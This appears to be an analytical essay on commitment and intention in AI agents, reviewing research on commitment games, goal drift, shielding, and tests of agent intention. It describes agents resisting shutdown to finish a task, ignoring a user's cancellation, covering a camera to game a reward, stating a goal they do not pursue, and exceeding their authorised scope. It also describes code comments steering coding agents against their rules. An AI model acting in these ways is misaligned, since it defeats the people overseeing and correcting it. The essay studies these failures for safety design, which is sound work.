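A promise can also change what others are willing to do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| First player defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two reward maximisers end up with −2 each. If only one player binds itself to cooperate, it does worse and gets −3, because the other defects and gets 0.

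Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, make the promise depend on everyone's agreement. Each round of their Markov commitment game has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If every agent commits, the environment makes them all carry out their proposals. If any agent refuses, they all choose their actions freely.

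If both players have proposed to cooperate, accepting gives each of them −1. Refusing leads to free choice, where both defect and get −2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. Defection is still an equilibrium, so the agents have to learn to make useful proposals. In Zhu and colleagues' training method, each agent considers how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. An optional term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than free choice.

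In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one group of agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents trained independently settled on defection. The first group cooperated only because the environment enforced their agreements. Whenever an agreement failed, their probability of cooperating fell to nearly zero.

Agreements that cover several rounds can achieve more than agreements about one. In another game, each player picks action 1 or action 2. If they pick the same action, both get 0. Otherwise, the one who picked action 2 gets 2 points and the other loses 1. No agreement about a single round benefits both players, but if they take turns, each gains 1 point every two rounds. A player who reconsidered at every step would refuse the losing turn, but the trained agents learned to alternate when they could commit to several rounds at once.

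The earlier proof that a perfect reward maximiser never needs to commit assumed that nobody relies on its plans. These games drop that assumption, and the agents gain from commitment even though they are still reward maximisers and limited computation isn't the reason. The commitment in these games is also stricter than Bratman's, since an agent can't reconsider during the period the agreement covers. In the simulations, the environment enforces the agreement. Robots from two companies would need a substitute, such as a contract with penalties, and would have to trust that it worked.

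### An AI that commits so that people can choose

An AI can also commit to how it will respond to people, without settling on a goal of its own. Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI designed to preserve human power would do this. By a person's power they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure it in bits:

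power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the person's chance of achieving goal g, reduced for delay, and the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. The exponent ζ, with a suggested value of 2, is above 1 so that reliable chances count for more.

Suppose a robot has two buttons and plans to bring tea if someone presses the left one and coffee if they press the right one. If the buttons have no labels, the person has to guess and has a 50% chance of getting either drink when they want it. Ignoring delay, their power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, both chances rise to 100% and the person's power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The robot gains nothing for itself and doesn't need to know which drink the person wants.

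Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this under several assumptions:

- The robot can bind itself at the start to any policy that involves no random choices.
- There is one person, who is perfectly rational and thinks that the robot might take any action it hasn't ruled out.
- The person's possible goals don't depend on whether the robot commits.
- The robot always takes the action that its measure of long-term human power ranks highest.

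The robot then never does worse, and usually does better, by committing at the start to the policy it would have found best without commitment. The person can plan around what the robot will do instead of everything it might do.

Some of these assumptions are strong. Heitzig and Potham advise against always taking the highest-ranked action, because their measure might miss something important about power. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover the robot they recommend. The restriction to one person also matters, because with two people, a robot that reliably obeys whoever presses first could help one of them shut the other out. Real people also forget what the labels mean, or don't believe them.

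An earlier version of the argument, in Heitzig and Potham's (2025) *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, models people differently. The robot assumes that people expect the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Each commitment removes some bad possibilities, so in this model it can only improve what a person expects from each action. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot an incentive to commit, not because it is realistic. That is reasonable for a designer, but it means the model can't show that people would actually benefit. Their experiment, in which a simulated robot learned to fetch a key and unlock a door for a person, didn't test commitments either.

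The robot can also commit to a procedure for correcting mistakes. In one of the 2026 examples, a person gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, and the robot commits to obeying only after a set number of matching instructions. If they don't match, the person starts again. With a small discount for delay, the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two, so the best commitment in this example is to ask once and then obey.

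### The disadvantages of being predictable

Anyone whose interests conflict with a predictable agent's can exploit it. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to refuse deals in which they would cooperate while the other player defected, which protects them from a partner that always proposes to defect. But they also learned to accept deals in which they would defect while the other player cooperated. An agent that promised to cooperate unconditionally would therefore lose to them, so it is safer to promise to cooperate only if the other player does too.

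Machines may be able to exploit people in a similar way. In the navigation game, the reward maximiser ignored the other player, yet people still left it the destination it had headed for first. They also took more extra steps when playing with the maximiser than with another person, perhaps because they had to do all the adapting. This did them little harm in a game where both players could use the same destination. On a narrow pavement, a delivery robot that always signals early and never gives way could get its preferred route every time.

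An agent can also lose more by committing than it gains from others' trust. Suppose a partner can spend 2 points preparing for an agent's visit and gets 5 points if the agent comes. The agent gets 3 points from a visit if the partner has prepared, and nothing otherwise. On 70% of days, the agent can earn 4 points elsewhere.

| What the agent does | How often it visits | Agent's average | Partner's average |
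|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every better offer | 30% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Promises to visit on half the days | 50% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Promises to visit every day | 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An agent that takes every better offer loses its partner's help, because it isn't worth it for the partner to spend 2 points on a 30% chance of getting 5. The agent earns more by promising to visit every day, even though it then turns down 4 points for 3 on most days. It earns even more with the weaker promise, but the partner earns less. If the other offer were worth 5 points instead of 4, the agent would earn 3.5 by taking it whenever it came up, more than it would from visiting every day.

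A promise may also outlast its purpose. A robot that has promised to deliver a tool by three o'clock may still deliver it after the colleague has borrowed another one. A robot that has bound itself to a policy based on a wrong model of people also can't correct the policy when it discovers the mistake. A condition that ends the promise would help, but it matters who decides whether the condition has been met. If the colleague can cancel the delivery, she can count on the robot for as long as she needs the tool. But she has to predict the robot's judgement if it can cancel whenever it thinks the tool is no longer useful, and the promise was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

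## Does commitment make an AI agent safer?

Commitment can make an AI agent safer if a person has checked what the agent is committed to and can still cancel the commitment. Otherwise, it mainly makes the agent's goal last longer, whether the goal is good or bad. Commitment has three possible safety benefits: a filter can exclude forbidden actions before the agent weighs them, a supervisor can approve and check a declared plan, and a stable goal can make the agent harder to distract.

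### Excluding forbidden actions

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server without deleting any backups. A designer who relies on rewards alone might subtract 50 points for each backup deleted. If a job worth 80 points needs the space taken up by one backup, a reward maximiser deletes it and comes out 30 points ahead. An agent that intends to keep the backups rules out deleting one without comparing points.

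However, an ordinary filter has an override, and many overrides would let through an option worth 80 points. The designer therefore has to exempt the ban from the override, which makes the ban stricter than an intention in Bratman's sense. A reward maximiser can get the same protection from a shield, which checks an agent's actions and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Towards Responsible AI* describes shields and tests them on simulated cars to prevent collisions. A shield works whether or not the agent has intentions, so the safety comes from the ban rather than from commitment.

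A ban also works only as well as the test that enforces it. A filter that looks for the delete command won't stop an agent from overwriting the backups with empty files. A broader ban on touching backups might block the nightly job that creates them. Rosie's filter could make both kinds of mistake, but here, letting through a single harmful action could lose the company's data for good. An agent that searches through many ways of freeing space is fairly likely to find a harmful one that the filter allows, because the filter has removed the obvious ways and left the ones its designer didn't think of.

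### Approving a declared plan

A supervisor who reads an agent's plan, such as "compress the log files, then archive the old videos", can object before the agent touches any files. If the agent chooses again at every step, it may abandon the plan an hour after the supervisor approves it. A committed agent keeps to the plan, so the approval stays useful. This is probably the best safety argument for commitment, but it assumes that the agent follows the plan it declares, and a language model can write one plan and then act on another.

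A designer can close this gap by having ordinary program code store the plan and hold the agent to it. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built such an agent for a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The language model could only make proposals, and the code decided which to accept. The agent's score for abandoning its plan was 0 with the plan store switched on and 1 with it switched off, meaning that without the store the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step.

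This result is less impressive than it looks. When the store was off, the program scored the agent against the plan the full system would have made, but never showed the agent that plan, so we would expect the agent to stray from it. The score of 1 also comes from only two usable runs of one game, and none of the project's 52 runs completed a level. The experiment shows that code can hold an agent to a plan, but gives no evidence that the plans were good.

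### Keeping a goal under pressure

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent had to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch.

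The drift score compares this run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of money invested in line with the goal without pressure − share with pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its money in line with its goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Negative results count as 0, and the maximum is 1.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal nearly eliminated the drift. An explicit goal therefore provided much of what we might want from a commitment, at least while the agent only had to keep doing the same thing.

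A second test required the agent to switch goals, for example to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then minimise emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs, although it was slightly slow to sell its old stocks in the hardest conditions. The models were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

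The agents that failed the second test persisted too much, continuing as before when they were instructed to change. To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, the unit of text a model processes. The agents then drifted much less, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When the researchers replaced the agents' own earlier replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that the models tend to copy patterns in the record, though most of the correlations supporting this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

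An agent that copies its earlier choices can easily look committed, because those choices still serve its goal as long as the goal stays the same. Once the goal changes, copying leads to the wrong choices. An agent with an intention in Bratman's sense would also have to notice when the temporary goal's condition had been met.

Newer models did better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same simulated fund. All except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. An agent that would have kept to the goal on its own may therefore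 repeat another agent's mistakes when it takes over that agent's work.

These experiments also give mixed evidence on whether an agent's stated goal matches its behaviour. Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini did in most runs, which matched how much each had drifted. But some of Menon and colleagues' agents identified the right goal and still kept money in the wrong stocks. A supervisor who read only what these agents wrote would have thought they were pursuing the right goal.

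Competing pressure can also come from the material an agent works on. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents an explicit rule and 12 programming tasks in a row. Under one rule, the agent had to save time in a payment system by not rechecking users' logins, while comments in the code argued that this was unsafe. In ten runs, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule on the first task, but by the ninth it was breaking it in every run. The other two models mostly followed the rule. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience, the agents rarely broke it.

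The rule was bad for security, which is a reason to side with GPT-5 mini. But anyone who can edit the code can write a comment, so an attacker could use a fake security warning to stop an agent from following legitimate instructions. The agents also didn't always err towards caution. Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule requiring it to anonymise users' data in response to comments that the full data would be more useful.

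Saebo and colleagues detected violations by searching the finished code for particular text. A designer could use the same search as a filter to reject code before anyone used it, whatever the comments had led the model to do. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a more flexible approach, leaving the working models unchanged and training a separate agent to steer them back when they drift.

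Agents can also give up too soon even when they have no competing goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of items and used a separate program to count the valid ones. The agents completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three out of nine in each condition when the target was 100. A stronger commitment would help here, as long as the agent relied on the program's count instead of its own belief that it had finished.

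A more persistent agent doesn't necessarily respect limits, so persistence and staying within scope need separate tests. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident concerns agents that probably broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

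### When the agent should change its goal

A low drift score is good only if the assigned goal is good. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the agent decided the order in which patients were treated in a simulated emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and the agent received messages urging it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept following their instructions, so they got low drift scores. A hospital would presumably want the agent to question this goal, or at least to accept a correction quickly.

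Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They also point out that agents could currently do only limited harm through deception because they don't hold a goal for long. But two of their other tests suggest that an agent can both resist pressure and accept correction. In the first, the agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions without sending a message about the change. In the second, a user message contradicted the assigned goal from the start.

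| Model | After the researchers edited its instructions | When a user contradicted its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Adopted the new goal | Kept the assigned goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the new goal | Followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) | Kept the old goal | Followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Kept the old goal | Usually kept the assigned goal |

GPT-5.1 changed its goal when its instructions were silently edited and kept it when only the user disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its goal after the edit but changed it when the user disagreed. It was clearly willing to follow a new request, so it may have missed the edit rather than resisted it. The version that reasons before answering usually did adopt the new goal. These models are now older than the leading ones, and the silent-edit test may exaggerate how hard they are to correct, because a real correction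 would normally arrive as a visible message.

### Cancelling a task halfway

Suppose a user asks an agent to email 200 conference invitations. After the agent has sent 100, the venue closes and the user writes, "Stop, cancel this."

In one design, the agent treats the message as a proposal for a rival option, "stop now". Stopping is incompatible with the agent's intention, so the filter drops it unless the override is triggered. Suppose the agent values finishing at 10 points and stopping at 3, and the override requires a rival to be worth at least 1 point more than the current plan. The agent then filters out the cancellation without deliberating and sends the other 100 invitations.

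The designer could fix this case by making obeying a cancellation worth 12 points, but the agent would still ignore the user during any task it valued at 20. A reward maximiser has the same problem because it also compares 3 with 10 and carries on. An agent without commitments therefore isn't automatically easier to correct.

In a second design, the agent automatically reconsiders its plan whenever the user cancels. Reconsidering needn't change the plan, however. If the agent still values finishing at 10 points and stopping at 3, it will think about the message and then send the remaining invitations. This design guarantees only that the agent considers the instruction, and most users want a cancel button to do more than that.

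For the cancellation to take effect, the designer also has to rule out sending the rest of the invitations as an option. Cohen and Levesque's weaker kind of commitment can do this, because the agent can intend to send the invitations only as long as the user wants it to. When she cancels, the intention ends. The agent then only has to decide how to stop, for example whether to ask her about telling the first 100 people that the event is off.

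A task can sometimes be stopped without switching off the agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* distinguishes between revoking an agent's mandate, which ends its authority to act for someone, and shutting it down, which ends its operation. A customer may have the power to revoke the mandate, while the company that runs the agent may have the power to shut it down. An agent halfway through moving money between two accounts should lose permission to start new transfers, but it may need to keep running until it has completed or reversed the current one. This exception could become a loophole if the agent decides for itself which steps it covers, so the designer should specify them in advance.

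The trigger also has to check who sent the message. If any text that reads "cancel" ends the task, a web page or a comment in a file could stop the agent. Saebo and colleagues' results suggest that we shouldn't leave this judgement to the model alone. The surrounding program could accept cancellations only through a channel that belongs to the user and treat similar text from elsewhere as ordinary information.

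Neither design stops an agent from trying to prevent the cancellation. An agent whose reward depends on sending all 200 invitations has a reason not to tell the user that the venue has closed. A committed agent has this incentive because it looks for ways to achieve its goal, and a reward maximiser has it because a cancellation would lower its expected reward. The designer therefore has to address the reward as well as the trigger.

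### Why commitment can't repair a mistaken reward

A cleaning robot might earn a point for every hour in which its camera sees no dirt. It could earn these points by cleaning, but covering the camera takes less work, so a reward maximiser covers the camera. A committed agent that deliberates with the same reward also forms the intention to cover it, and then filters out options that would uncover it, without weighing them against its mistaken plan.

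Reconsidering the plan often doesn't help either, because the robot uses the same reward each time. It can discover an easier way to cover the camera, but its calculation doesn't include the fact that the designer wanted a clean floor. That information has to come from outside, such as from a person who sees what the robot has done.

Commitment can still limit the damage from a mistaken reward if a person chooses or approves the means. Suppose the owner approves a plan to vacuum the floor and the robot can't depart from it without asking. The owner has approved a method that cleans the floor, and the commitment keeps the robot to that method for this task, even if covering the camera would earn more reward. If the owner approves a vaguer plan, such as "reduce the visible dirt", the robot can still cover the camera.

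### Finding out what a trained agent intends

A correct reward can also produce an agent with the wrong goal, and this may not show until circumstances change. In CoinRun, a video game used to train agents, the player must collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on these levels learned to run to the end, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it elsewhere. The agent's route during training could not have shown whether it was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level.

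Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a way to tell such goals apart. They say an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action guaranteed to cause the same outcome would be just as good for the agent.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Suppose the money is worth 10 points to him and losing the garage costs him 2, so the fire gives him 8 points. We can test each outcome by guaranteeing it without a fire:

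| What we guarantee | Bob's points with a fire | Bob's points without a fire | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurance money | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| The loss of Alice's car | 8 | 0 | No |

Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the money came anyway, but he would still start it if something else was going to destroy the car.

In the formal version, the agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. It intends a set of outcomes Y if

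E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set passes the test. U is the agent's total reward, and the expectations use the agent's own beliefs. The test considers sets because an agent can have several reasons that are sufficient only together. For example, Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, but wouldn't give for any one of these alone. She intends all three, but not the newsletter she receives as a result. The full definition also restricts each outcome to the circumstances in which the agent meant to cause it.

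The definition covers means as well as ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. Suppose fetching the coffee earns 10 points, resisting loses 1, and someone will switch the robot off if it doesn't resist. Resisting gives 9 points and not resisting gives 0, so the robot resists. If we guarantee that the robot will stay on, not resisting gives 10, so it no longer resists. By this test, the robot intends to stay on. A harmless goal can lead to a dangerous intention, and the test can detect it.

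Researchers usually don't know what a trained agent believes or values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which the researcher changes the world to guarantee the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. This test agrees with the version based on beliefs and values if the agent always responds optimally to such changes and abandons its alternative policy only for a strict gain. In CoinRun, researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent. The original agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

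Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting about yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

The test's result was doubtful in another case. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user, since it refused when the user already had the knowledge. More likely, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. With language models, it is hard to guarantee an outcome without also changing how the model understands the situation.

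### Measuring intention after an accident

After an accident, an investigator can use Cano Córdoba and colleagues' measure ρ, which is 1 if the agent's policy made the accident as likely as possible and 0 if it made it as unlikely as possible. Their "scope of agency", σ, is the gap between the accident's highest and lowest possible probabilities.

For a whole sequence of states, they weight the average of ρ by σ, so moments when the agent had more influence count for more. If ρ is 0.9 when σ is 0.6, and 0.3 when σ is 0.2, the weighted average is 0.75.

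Their test case is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. They count a ρ of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and a ρ of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, provided that the average σ is at least 0.5. In the original accident, ρ was 0.73 but σ was only 0.18, so the car had too little influence for a verdict. They therefore generated similar scenarios by varying the ice, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution, and did the same for two other driving policies:

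| Driving policy | Scenarios analysed | Average ρ | Average σ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The extra scenarios clearly separated policies that had looked alike in the original accident. But the method needs an accurate model of the road, the car and the pedestrian, and the agent's policy in a form the model can use. The verdict also depends on which other policies the analyst includes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near, because including them would have made ordinary driving look more reckless. They acknowledge that the method can't take account of what the agent believed.

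A high ρ also doesn't show whether an agent intends a collision or is indifferent to it. Suppose a car's reward depends only on arriving early. It may drive past the crossing so fast that no other policy would make a collision much more likely, which gives it a high ρ for hitting the pedestrian. With Ward and colleagues' test, we could guarantee in a simulator that the car arrives early and see whether it slows down. If it does, but doesn't slow down when the collision is guaranteed instead, then it intended to arrive early and the collision was a side effect. The car is dangerous in either case, but if it is indifferent, its designer has to add a penalty for hitting pedestrians to the reward. If it is trying to hit them, the designer has to find out why.

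Neither method measures commitment. In the corridor with two restaurants, a reward maximiser and a committed agent that are both walking west would stop if someone guaranteed them the western meal, so both pass Ward and colleagues' test for intending to get it. To tell them apart, a researcher could make the other restaurant slightly better halfway through the walk and watch whether the agent turns round. The researcher could also tell the agent to stop. An agent that ignores the better restaurant but obeys the instruction has the kind of commitment that a supervisor can use.
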